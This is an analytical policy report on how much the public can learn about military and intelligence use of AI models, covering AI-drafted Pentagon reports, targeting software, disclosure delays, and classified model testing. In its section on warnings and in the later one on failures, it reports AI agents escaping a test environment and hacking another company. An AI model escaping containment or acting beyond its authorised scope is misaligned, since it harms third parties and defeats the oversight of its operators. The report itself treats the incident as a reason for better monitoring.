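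Some staff are also using AI to write reports for Congress. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) covers the officials' remarks, and *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (ChatAI, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of Ars Technica's reporting, gives more detail. Michael said a report that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five, though he seems to have been illustrating what the tool can do and may not have had a particular report in mind. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, said he told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report that Congress required. The team came back a week later and called the result the best report it had written in five years.

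That was the team's assessment of its own report, which nobody has identified. It is also unclear how the Pentagon checks such drafts before sending them to Congress. Congress supervises the department partly through these reports, so an invented fact in one could mislead the people best placed to ask about military AI.

Michael expected the move off Claude, about 90% complete in early September, to finish by the end of that month. He didn't say whether the 90% measured systems or volume of work, so the last tenth could include a system that thousands of people use or consist of many small tools. He was more specific about Maven, where all the work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. His remarks put on record that OpenAI's and xAI's models are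 on the platform that the US military uses for targeting, though he was mainly trying to show that users didn't miss Claude.

The official who does four hours' work in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API (a connection through which other software can call the model), so it couldn't work inside the official's email inbox. This may also explain the official's complaint about agents, because an agent confined to the chat window is much less useful than one that can read and answer email. The time saving is one enthusiast's estimate, but the official had no obvious reason to flatter the department and had asked for anonymity to speak candidly. GenAI.mil could have two million weekly users and still be far behind the commercial version in the view of a demanding user.

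### How long the reports took

Each lag below is the time from a use to its earliest known public report. For uses that continued over time, the lag runs from the approximate start.

| Reported use | When | First report | Lag | Sourcing | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the Venezuela operation | 3 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 41 days | Anonymous | No confirmation |
| Claude in the Iran strikes | 28 February 2026 | By 1 March 2026 | About a day | Anonymous | Confirmed AI tools in general |
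| Over-reliance on AI before the Minab strike | 28 February 2026 | September 2026 | Six to seven months | Anonymous officials in the inquiry | Report unpublished |
| GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users | June 2026 | June 2026 | Days or weeks | Named official | Official figure |
| Lavender in Gaza | From October 2023 | April 2024 | About six months | Six anonymous officers | Army disputed the account |
| Israel's surge in use of Microsoft and OpenAI services | March 2024 | February 2025 | About 11 months | Internal company data | Microsoft later confirmed supplying AI services |
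| Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's cloud | From 2022 | August 2025 | About three years | Leaked documents and sources | Microsoft confirmed part |

Reporters can learn quickly that a model was used in an operation, especially when the model is already in the news, as Claude was after Trump ordered agencies to stop using it the day before the war began. They took much longer to learn how heavily people relied on AI, because they needed internal documents, or sources who had worked on an inquiry or with the system itself. Some people inside the Pentagon, however, knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to the Hindustan Times.

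The table almost certainly understates the usual delay before disclosure, because it can include only uses that have become public. A use that will first become public in 2030, for example, is missing from it. If half of all operational uses never leak, the typical use has no disclosure date.

### Why some uses leak and others don't

Sources have their own reasons for talking to reporters. The Journal's story about Venezuela appeared while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over their contract. The news that Claude had helped capture Maduro could embarrass Anthropic, which wanted limits on military use, or show that the Pentagon needed the company. Readers don't know which side the sources were on, if either.

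After the strike on the school, the officials who spoke to the Times were uneasy about President Trump's attempts to blame Iran. That gave them a motive to establish American responsibility, but no obvious motive to clear AI. Officers who had championed Maven may have had one, since they would prefer the fault to lie with the database. The people who maintain the database would prefer to see the software blamed. Bloomberg's sources also pointed to staff cuts and to the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day, so some of them may have wanted to shift the blame to those above them.

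Vendors talk about their systems when it helps sell them. CSIS notes that the government and its industry partners are sharing more about Maven than ever before. These disclosures help outsiders understand what the system can do, but a demonstration is a poor guide to how tired officers use it during a war.

A mistake's consequences also affect whether it reaches the press. The school strike left rubble, grieving families and satellite images, and no other country in the war fires Tomahawks. The public probably wouldn't have heard if bad data had led Maven to recommend an empty warehouse, or if the software had correctly flagged another school and an officer had removed it from the list. Leaked cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI makes targeting worse or better.

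Coverage is also uneven between companies. OpenAI and xAI now have models in Maven, and neither has had a public dispute with the Pentagon like Anthropic's. Most of what is public about how their models are used there is Michael's remark that people like one and that the other is fast.

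## What indirect traces in public data show

Even if nobody leaks information about it, a secret programme can leave unintended traces, because it has to buy materials and take people away from other work. In two well-known cases, outsiders correctly guessed from such traces that secret work on nuclear weapons was under way. Their methods only partly apply to military AI, but a recent study has tried something similar with published government documents.

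### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb but not which metal it depended on. Colleagues who knew wouldn't tell them. One of the economists, Armen Alchian, tried to find out from share prices. He looked up in a government yearbook which companies produced the likely metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and asked a stockbroker for their recent share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply. In January 1954 he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it. On 1 March the United States tested a lithium-fuelled bomb at Bikini Atoll.

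The memo no longer exists, so the story depends on Alchian's recollections, and he misremembered the prices. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the analysis from old newspapers and found that the shares ended December at about $5, up 46% from their low in mid-September. They rose much faster in January and February but reached $13 only three weeks after the test.

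A rise of that size in a small company's shares could be due to chance. Struby (2024) tested this in *Explosive returns* by taking the average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal and adding up how far later returns exceeded it. The excess was statistically significant for most of the period from mid-November to mid-December, so Alchian's reading of the prices was reasonable. The result is fragile, though, because the excess is no longer significant at the usual 5% level if the baseline period ends in June instead of July.

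The rise could also have happened because traders heard in advance about the company's revenue. On 30 November, the company reported revenue per share eight times as high as a year earlier. The two explanations could overlap if the government's orders had raised the revenue. Lithium's possible use in hydrogen bombs was also not entirely secret, since *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952.

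Alchian's problem was unusually easy in some ways. He knew that the project existed, he had only a few metals to consider, and one small company depended heavily on lithium. Newhard left DuPont and Westinghouse out of his reconstruction because they were too large and diversified for one metal to affect their share prices. Microsoft's and Google's share prices would likewise hardly move if an intelligence agency bought more of their AI. Palantir is a better candidate for this method because government work is a large part of its business, but its share price couldn't show which company's model Maven uses.

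### The missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover a form of nuclear fission in 1940, wanted the Soviet Union to resume the fission research it had suspended when Germany invaded. He found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

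Flyorov was right about the Americans. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own account of its bomb project, excerpted by Atomic Archive, says that physicists tried in 1939 to agree to withhold their results, but failed because a leading French physicist refused. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published, mainly to hold back papers on uranium fission.

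But Flyorov couldn't have told from the journals alone why the papers had stopped. Soviet nuclear research had halted because most physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists could have done the same. He also seems to have drawn too strong a conclusion about Germany. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found no German fission papers either and told Stalin that the Germans must also be working on a bomb. Germany did have a uranium project but essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

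It is unclear whether the letter made any difference. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, and intelligence had also arrived about German work. Stalin had much better evidence than a gap in the journals when he signed an order in September 1942 to investigate a uranium bomb.

Gaps in the public record are even harder to interpret when the subject is AI. Companies already withhold research to protect it from competitors, so a laboratory that stopped publishing on a subject wouldn't stand out. The PLA procurement requests that CSET collected are no longer online, possibly because officials realised how much the requests revealed, or just because the site removes old notices.

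### Looking for AI-written text in government publications

If officials use language models to write, some of that text may appear in documents they publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), a pilot study for a July 2026 workshop, looked for such text in 3,068 documents from ten government-related sources, four American and six Chinese. It compared documents from 2024 to 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were widely available.

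Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-written text using Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram splits a document into passages, estimates whether a model wrote each one, and scores the document from 0 to 1 according to the share of its text that was flagged. They averaged these scores for each source and year. A score of 0.10 means that Pangram flagged, on average, a tenth of each document. That could happen if one essay in ten were entirely AI-written, or if every essay contained a few AI-written paragraphs.

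In 2021, every source scored close to zero. By 2026, the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources (95% interval 0.02–0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01–0.11). Four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI writing: the PLA's official newspaper, the US Army's journal *Military Review*, China's internet regulator and its science ministry. The table gives the results for the three military sources, including news from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

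| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval for 2026 | Documents from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 | 100 |
| *Military Review*, essays | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 | 35 |
| DARPA news | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 | 13 |

The most striking result is for *PLA Daily*, whose score rose from almost nothing to 0.16 in 2025, the year in which Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA notices asking for tools based on DeepSeek. The two findings are consistent, but Pangram can't tell which model wrote a passage, so the newspaper's writers may have used a model other than DeepSeek.

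The DARPA score of 0.08 is much weaker evidence. The agency had supplied only 13 documents for 2026 when collection stopped on 25 April, so the score is equivalent to about one AI-written article. The White House science office supplied just five documents for 2026, so the absence of a signal there doesn't mean much either.

The intervals around the two national averages overlap almost entirely, so the averages don't show that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones. The averages also depend on which sources the researchers chose, since each source counts equally. Without *PLA Daily*, the Chinese average would fall to about 0.05, the same as the American one.

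Most of the evidence that Pangram works well in Chinese comes from the company that makes it. But Pangram flagged almost nothing in the 2021 baseline of Chinese documents, which were written before chatbots were common, so it evidently doesn't mislabel much ordinary official prose as AI writing, at least not prose from that year. The baseline can't show how much AI writing Pangram misses. If it misses more in Chinese than in English, the true Chinese figures are higher than the reported ones.

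Pangram also partly funded the study, and it benefits if people believe its product can reveal what governments are doing. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose the grant and say they chose the detector because independent evaluations had rated it the best commercial one. Other researchers could check the result by running a different detector on the same public documents, which would be worth doing before anyone relied on these figures.

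A flagged document also isn't necessarily an official's work. A Tsinghua University professor signed one commentary that scored 1.00 and appeared on a Chinese government site. *Military Review* publishes essays by serving officers and defence researchers, who may have written them at home with a private AI account. The journal's score was already significantly above zero in 2025, and GenAI.mil opened only that December, so the portal can't explain most of the early use.

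For the United States, the study adds little to what the Pentagon says about its own staff. If GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week, some of them have very likely used a model to write an article. For China, which publishes no comparable user count, the study is one of the few pieces of evidence of routine use by anyone working for the PLA. But that evidence comes from a newspaper, and an officer who asks a model which radar station to bomb first doesn't publish the answer. An army could use AI heavily in its targeting cells even if its journal banned AI-written essays.

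Atkinson and O'Bryan recognise most of these limits. They suggest running the same test every month on a fixed set of sources, publishing the selection rules in advance, and using any change in the results to decide where to look more closely. A sudden rise in the results for *PLA Daily*, for example, could prompt a search of procurement notices. This seems a sensible use for an inexpensive test, though it may become less useful once governments know about it, because writers can paraphrase a model's text to avoid detection and a ministry that doesn't want the publicity can tell them to do so.

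### Jobs, approvals, papers and people

Several other kinds of public record might show that an agency is using AI. All of them can mislead in both directions.

| Trace | What could cause a false alarm | What could hide real use |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | A contractor recruits for work it hasn't won, or reuses an old advertisement | The agency retrains its own staff, or the advertisement names no product |
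| Security approvals for cloud AI | A supplier gets approval and nobody uses the product | The approval is classified, or covers a larger platform that contains the model |
| Military research papers | Researchers try a model once and no unit adopts it | The authors can't publish, or the users aren't researchers |
| Staff moves | A company hires a former official for contacts or general advice | Staff stay with their employer and work at the agency on secondment |

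Job advertisements would be most useful for testing something outsiders already suspect. For example, OpenAI's contract allows the company to place engineers in military headquarters. An advertisement for an engineer with a top-secret clearance to work at a named command would suggest that OpenAI was at least preparing to place them there. If outsiders didn't know the contract's terms, the same advertisement could be for almost any kind of technical support.

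Security approvals are better evidence because they apply to a specific product and a specific kind of network. For example, an outsider who learned that ChatGPT had passed its security testing for GenAI.mil would have known that access was probably close.

This method can miss a lot on classified networks. Claude Gov reached those networks through other companies' platforms, so someone looking only for an approval in Anthropic's name could have overlooked it.

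Research papers contain more technical detail than either. For example, outsiders learned from the PLA researchers' paper on adapting Meta's Llama which model the researchers had used and for what task. Chinese patents can reveal similar experiments. But researchers get credit for trying new things, so papers are better evidence of experiments than of what an ordinary unit does. Papers also become less informative as a technology becomes more common, because routine uses, such as a staff officer summarising reports with a chatbot, are not new enough to publish.

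Staff moves were useful clues to the Soviet bomb project, although the evidence came from intelligence reports rather than public data. In June 1945, British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. In August, news came that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist known for his work on separating isotopes, had flown to Moscow about a month earlier. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes both cases.

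Riehl turned out to be an excellent clue because, according to Holloway, he became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for Soviet reactors. Hertz was a more ambiguous one, because he had not been directly involved in Germany's atomic programme. An AI researcher who leaves a company for an intelligence agency would be more ambiguous still. Seven uranium specialists who move together will probably work on uranium, but an agency might want someone who understands language models for anything from translation to checking the security of its own software.

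Even with good clues about people, the Americans didn't know how quickly the Soviet project was advancing. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on US atomic intelligence between 1942 and 1949, Houghton argues that the effort against the Soviet Union failed in collection, analysis and dissemination. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about two years behind the project's original schedule, yet Americans were astonished that it had taken so little time.

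## What warning is lost when state security use goes unmeasured

People who track AI hope to notice trouble early. An *early-warning indicator* is a measurement they watch because a change in it should come before a capability or harm that matters. For instance, a rise in the number of firms that let AI agents make payments might come before a rise in fraud by agents. Hardly any public evidence on military and intelligence use works like this, because it arrives late, covers isolated cases or stops at the purchase. The case for worrying about this has four steps:

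1. Governments, researchers and companies watch indicators in order to foresee what AI will be able to do, how it will spread and what harm it will cause.
2. State security use differs from civilian use in ways that affect what can go wrong.
3. Outsiders can't observe most of that use.
4. Some warnings will therefore reach them late or never.

### How well each step holds up

Public warnings sometimes change policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts this among the reasons the Trump administration, which had preferred to leave AI companies alone, issued two directives in June that took a more cautious approach. But warnings alone don't prevent incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped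 from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. It recommends collecting reports of harm once people are using a model. Such a system would miss harms from military use unless the armed forces took part.

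State security use differs from civilian use most obviously in its stakes, since a bad summary can get people killed. The models may also behave differently, as with the Claude Gov versions, which refuse less. Soldiers and analysts give the models secret data, and foreign intelligence services have a strong motive to plant false information where a model will read it. These are mostly differences of degree, because banks also handle confidential data and face hostile actors.

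Much military use is also ordinary. If a model on GenAI.mil gets the travel rules wrong, some civilian office has probably already found the same fault. The second step is therefore true only of the part of military use that includes intelligence and targeting, which is probably small by volume.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap in what outsiders can observe. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for studies that test AI for foreign policy, which they define to include the use of force. They screened mostly by title and abstract, using keywords to pick out 1,370 candidates and language models to help classify them. Only 12 papers fit. Seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* as a stand-in for real decisions, and five dealt with foreign policy more directly, for example by testing whether language models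 escalate conflicts in wargames or take sides in territorial disputes.

Pozniak and Sania express this as 0.015% of the records, but the count of 12 is more useful because the percentage depends on how much unrelated machine learning research the collection contains. They also checked 500 of the records that their keywords had excluded and found no misses. If those 500 were a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly 470 overlooked papers. The real number is probably far lower, but 12 is best read as a minimum.

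They also accept that governments and their suppliers may run classified evaluations. The count is therefore evidence of what the public can learn, but it can't show how carefully the Pentagon tests its tools. Pozniak and Sania think the published research is thin partly because governments hide their tasks and data, and vendors have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. As a result, they write, "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". That is plausible as a tendency, though Claude's part in the Iran campaign became public in about a day.

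The last step follows from the other three only if outsiders have no other way to get the same warning in time and someone among them can do something useful with it. Both assumptions are more reasonable for some kinds of warning than for others. Public testing of the models themselves might provide the same warning, but part of that testing has recently become secret.

### Model testing behind classification

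The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of roughly 30 people in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. On 5 May 2026 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to do. According to CNN's Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. The White House also told it to stop communicating with the public.

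On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer such a model for government testing up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts, such as Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026), describe this as 30 days before *public* release, which could come much later than release to partners.

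White House officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On the eve of the meeting, they wouldn't say which measures the tests used or how the results would be reported (Khaleej Times, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, 2026). The next day, Tucker called these arrangements "secret safety measures" (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

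Some of the framework's contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned that classification might let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Because the definitions are so loose, the government could do this without revising the framework's text.

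These tests examine models before release and don't measure how the military uses them, but their published results are also evidence about the military's tools. Senator Ted Budd made a similar point about China. After press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, he praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. By November the centre, now renamed, had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

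The public may not have lost very much. In May, CAISI said it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but even then American officials didn't say which models it had tested, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. A Semafor columnist suspects that the government doesn't yet have much to hide. This fits Gold's account, since people familiar with the matter told her that even the companies were unsure which models the government would review. There is also a fair case for keeping the details of hacking tests from hackers, but it is weaker for comparisons of two models' overall scores, of the kind CAISI used to publish.

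### Growing reliance

A military headquarters can come to depend on an AI model without any event that a reporter would notice. Going back becomes a little harder each month as staff stop practising the old methods and other software comes to rely on the model's output. Researchers could detect this dependence in civilian firms by asking how they would manage for a week without AI. In the armed forces, outsiders tend to discover it when somebody tries to remove the model.

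The public learned only from the 2026 dispute with Anthropic that the Pentagon had been relying on a single model, Claude. Klare wrote that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some way in September, about six months after Trump had ordered them to stop. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay. A published list of the models on classified networks would have shown Congress in 2025 that a dispute with one company could disrupt military work.

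The damage seems to have been modest, if Emil Michael is right about how quickly the department moved to other models. Reliance on a whole type of model would be harder to undo. Pozniak and Sania worry that several ministries, or several allies, may use the same few models and so make the same mistakes. Two allied intelligence services could then reach the same wrong conclusion and each take the other's agreement as confirmation. Because the deployments are classified, outsiders can't tell how common this overlap is, and the allies may not be able to either.

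### Failures and near misses

The Hugging Face attack shows how much a disclosed failure can set off. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents of their own. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a House committee asked its chief executive for a briefing. OpenAI promised a technical report, and the companies tightened their testing procedures.

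If the agents had instead belonged to a military cyber unit and broken into the wrong network during a classified exercise, the unit might have investigated thoroughly. But other developers would have had no reason to check their own test environments that week.

The closest real case is the strike on the school in Minab. Because the Pentagon hasn't published its report, other armed forces that buy targeting software can't study what went wrong. Near misses are even less likely to become public, because they leave no damage to photograph. The White House's unpublished framework won't help with them because, according to Axios' September story *Scoop* (2026), it has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

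A hypothetical example illustrates how much secrecy could matter. Suppose five similar incidents precede a disaster, and each has the same chance *c* of becoming public. The chance that all five stay hidden is (1 − *c*)^5, so outsiders see at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)^5. This probability is 99% at *c* = 0.6, which might suit a commercial product with many users, and 23% at *c* = 0.05, a guess for a classified programme.

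| Chance that each incident becomes public | Average number public, out of five | Chance of seeing at least one, if independent | Chance of seeing at least one, if all five share one fate | Incidents needed for a 95% chance, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 99% | 60% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 83% | 30% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 41% | 10% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 23% | 5% | 59 |

The formula assumes that whether one incident becomes public doesn't affect whether the others do, which is doubtful for military programmes. If all five incidents happened in one programme, the same secrecy rules and the same small group of people would govern all of them. In the extreme case, either every incident becomes public or none does, and the chance of a warning drops to *c*. Dependence can also lead to more disclosure, because one leak may send reporters looking for others, but this doesn't improve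 the odds of the first discovery.

One incident may not be enough to convince anybody, since officials can dismiss it as a fluke. If it takes two, the chance of seeing at least two is 91% at *c* = 0.6 and about 2% at *c* = 0.05.

Worse incidents are also more likely to be disclosed. The public was almost certain to learn of the strike on the school in Minab, though not necessarily of the software's part in it. The incidents least likely to be disclosed are probably those in which an officer caught the error in time, and these would make the best warnings because nobody has died yet.

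### Capabilities that governments have first

A government might get a model that the public can't use or test. Mythos was such a model for part of 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that governments and companies could fix the flaws Mythos found, and the NSA was reportedly using it. According to Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access. The public was still warned, because Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do, and it later released the model widely. A company that built a similar model under a classified contract might not be free to announce it.

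The testing arrangement of June 2026 could create a smaller gap of the same kind. The NSA may see a model up to 30 days before the developer's chosen partners do. That month could be valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks and has a model that finds unknown flaws, though it is too short to matter for most other purposes. Trump's order provides for limits on how the government uses this early access, but if the framework contains them, outsiders can't read them.

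A longer-lasting gap could open between the public version of a model and one that an agency has adapted, for example by training it on secret data or removing its refusals. Outsiders can test the public version and treat the result as a rough minimum for what the adapted version can do. They can't tell how far the adapted version might exceed that minimum, and the difference would depend heavily on the task, since training on secret radar signals wouldn't make a model better at biology.

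### Rivalry by guesswork

When officials can't see how well a rival is using AI, they have to guess, and underestimating the rival usually looks like a worse mistake than overestimating it. So they may assume the rival is ahead and rush their own systems into service. The rival's officials see this and draw the same conclusion. Pozniak and Sania argue more generally that each government's decision to adopt AI can be sensible on its own and still speed up a race that leaves everyone less secure.

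Some evidence suggests that officials and experts do guess in this way. The Los Alamos researchers rated the PLA's position more highly than China's own military experts did. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope", in a passage that Klare quotes. He may be right, but his claim would be true of a very wide range of outcomes.

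Such guesses can affect policy. Gold reports that fear of falling behind China is a big reason Washington has hesitated to set rules for AI companies. CAISI's comparisons with DeepSeek, which have stopped, were one of the few public checks on that fear. They were only a partial check because they covered the models and not the PLA's use of them.

It is much harder to show that better information would slow a race. If China's armed forces are close behind, accurate figures would alarm American officials more than vague ones do. There is no clear public case yet of a government fielding a military AI system because it had overestimated a rival's. Guesses about a rival can also be right, as Flyorov's was about the American bomb project. Leaders don't depend on such guesses alone, since Stalin had better sources than Flyorov and presidents have better sources than magazine articles.

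### Domestic surveillance

People under surveillance seldom find out, so they can rarely complain. Language models could also make existing warning signs less useful. An agency that wanted to know more about a country's residents once had to collect more data or hire more analysts, and outsiders could sometimes track the number of warrants or data purchases. With a model, the agency could learn much more from the records it already has, and neither number would need to rise.

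There is no public evidence that an American agency has used a frontier model for mass surveillance of Americans. The closest American example is the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on that use. The refusal doesn't prove that anyone planned such surveillance, because the Pentagon may have objected to a supplier setting any limits at all. Klare notes that Trump's June memorandum on national security AI bars using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. Like the "any lawful use" clauses in contracts, the memorandum still allows any surveillance that existing law permits.

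The example of surveillance that actually took place comes from abroad, where Israel's Unit 8200 kept an archive of Palestinian phone calls. The comparison is imperfect because the people it listened to were not Israeli citizens, and cloud storage isn't a language model. But Microsoft hosted the archive and still needed reporters to tell it where to look, so other outsiders would probably not have noticed sooner.

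This loss is also the hardest to make up from other sources, because evidence that an agency is profiling people would normally come from inside the agency. A flaw in a model's code, by contrast, may turn up in any office that uses the model. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to privacy and civil rights.

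### Reasons to think that little is lost

The companies that supply AI to the armed forces also sell it to everyone else. Anyone can test ChatGPT, and a jump in ability would appear in public test scores whether or not the Pentagon disclosed anything. Public testing therefore largely reveals raw capability, which is a good reason to doubt that an army has secretly got far ahead of the market.

Public tests are less useful for the other losses, because a benchmark score doesn't measure whether a tired officer checks the output. They also depend on the companies, which can limit outside evaluators' access and ignore their findings. Some tests also require secret information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which is difficult for anyone but the government.

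A defender of secrecy could also say that a warning needs to reach only the people who can act on it. An NSA director can have a faulty system switched off, and a congressional committee can cut its budget, but newspaper readers can do neither. Cleared officials also see the operational details that make a warning useful, and Congress set up its intelligence committees partly to supervise programmes that it can't discuss in public. If this arrangement works, the public is not much less safe for knowing less.

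Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it works. Budd based his letter on a newspaper report, although a senator who had heard the same thing in a closed briefing would still have needed a public source to cite. The House committee asked OpenAI for a briefing only after the company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In August, members of Congress started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. Five Democratic senators complained that month of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models, Reuters reported, and called for a law to make testing permanent. At least some lawmakers, then, were getting important information late or not at all, though others may have known more and been unable to say so.

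Even a well-informed committee can't pass a classified warning to a hospital that uses the same model. Trump's order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could solve part of this problem if they share freely. But the companies and scientists best able to fix a fault often have no clearance, and some work in other countries.

Another reason for calm is that armed forces adopt AI slowly. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil years after its public release, and newer AI firms once faced long waits to get onto secret networks. If soldiers adopt each tool a year or two after civilians do, civilians will discover most of its faults first, and the existing trackers will record them. This seems right for office work, which suggests that the lack of public data on GenAI.mil removes relatively little warning.

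But agencies that adopt office tools late can still be the first to use AI for other work. Civilians don't choose bombing targets, so civilian experience won't reveal how a targeting cell behaves after accepting several hundred good suggestions in a row. The NSA reportedly had Mythos before the public did. Models also reach secret networks much sooner than they used to, so civilians have less time to find faults first.

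Leaks are the most obvious substitute for official disclosure, and they can be fast. The White House didn't let anyone photograph its testing framework, yet Axios described some of the contents on the day of the meeting. Reporters have also uncovered Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran, and the role of over-reliance on Maven in Minab. A sceptic could say that the important information becomes public, and that formal reporting would mostly add paperwork.

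Leaks often reveal dramatic single events, but they are bad at showing trends. A source is unlikely to tell a reporter that reliance on a model has risen by 4% since spring. Leaks are also incomplete. According to Axios, the people who attended the August meeting were relying largely on memory. Outsiders can't check their recollections against the text. Leaked stories also concentrate on disputes in Washington. Most of them in 2026 concerned Anthropic, while the switch to OpenAI's and xAI's models in Maven received very little attention.

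Finally, disclosure could do harm. A rival who learned which model a headquarters depended on would know what to attack. Published figures on adoption might also alarm other governments and speed up the race they were meant to calm. The PLA's procurement notices had this kind of effect when American researchers and two House committees cited them as evidence of a threat. The notices CSET collected are no longer online.

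That is a strong argument against publishing detailed requirements, but secrecy can also fuel a race, since officials who can't see a rival's programme tend to overestimate it. Foreign intelligence services may also already know much of what the public doesn't, in which case secrecy mainly keeps information from a country's own citizens and allies. The risk of disclosure depends largely on which facts a government releases. The Pentagon revealed very little that China could exploit when it announced how many people use GenAI.mil. It would reveal a great deal if it published which model a targeting cell relies on and which kinds of targets that model tends to get wrong.

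## How use could be reported without exposing operations

Governments already publish figures on some activities as sensitive as military AI. American intelligence agencies publish a yearly estimate of how many foreigners they target for surveillance, and most countries have at some point told the United Nations which weapons they bought and sold.

### Counting surveillance targets

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began publishing surveillance statistics in June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress later made some of them compulsory. ODNI released the thirteenth edition of the statistics on 1 April 2026, only three months after the end of the year it covers (ODNI, 2026).

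The main figure in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the number of targets under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The report estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. The total doesn't show who the targets were or which countries they lived in.

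ODNI explains how it counts and uses the same method each year, so readers can follow the trend, but they often can't learn what caused it. ODNI writes that the agencies often "cannot publicly disclose factors without revealing sensitive information", the usual official argument against fuller disclosure. In 2025, for instance, the surveillance court approved the use of Section 702 against international drug trafficking. That may have added targets, but ODNI doesn't attribute the increase to it.

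Totals without context can also mislead. At other agencies' request, the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities that it had originally masked in its reports, nearly double the previous year's 12,873. ODNI traces the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, the increase could look like a surge in spying on Americans.

The statistics cover only certain legal powers. For example, they leave out the number of people the agencies target abroad under Executive Order 12333, which does not require court approval. ODNI also revises old figures when audits change them.

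A similar report on AI would need to count the same thing each year, and "AI use" is harder to define than "surveillance target". If the Pentagon's total jumped without explanation, as NASA's did, some readers would find the figure useless and others would find it alarming.
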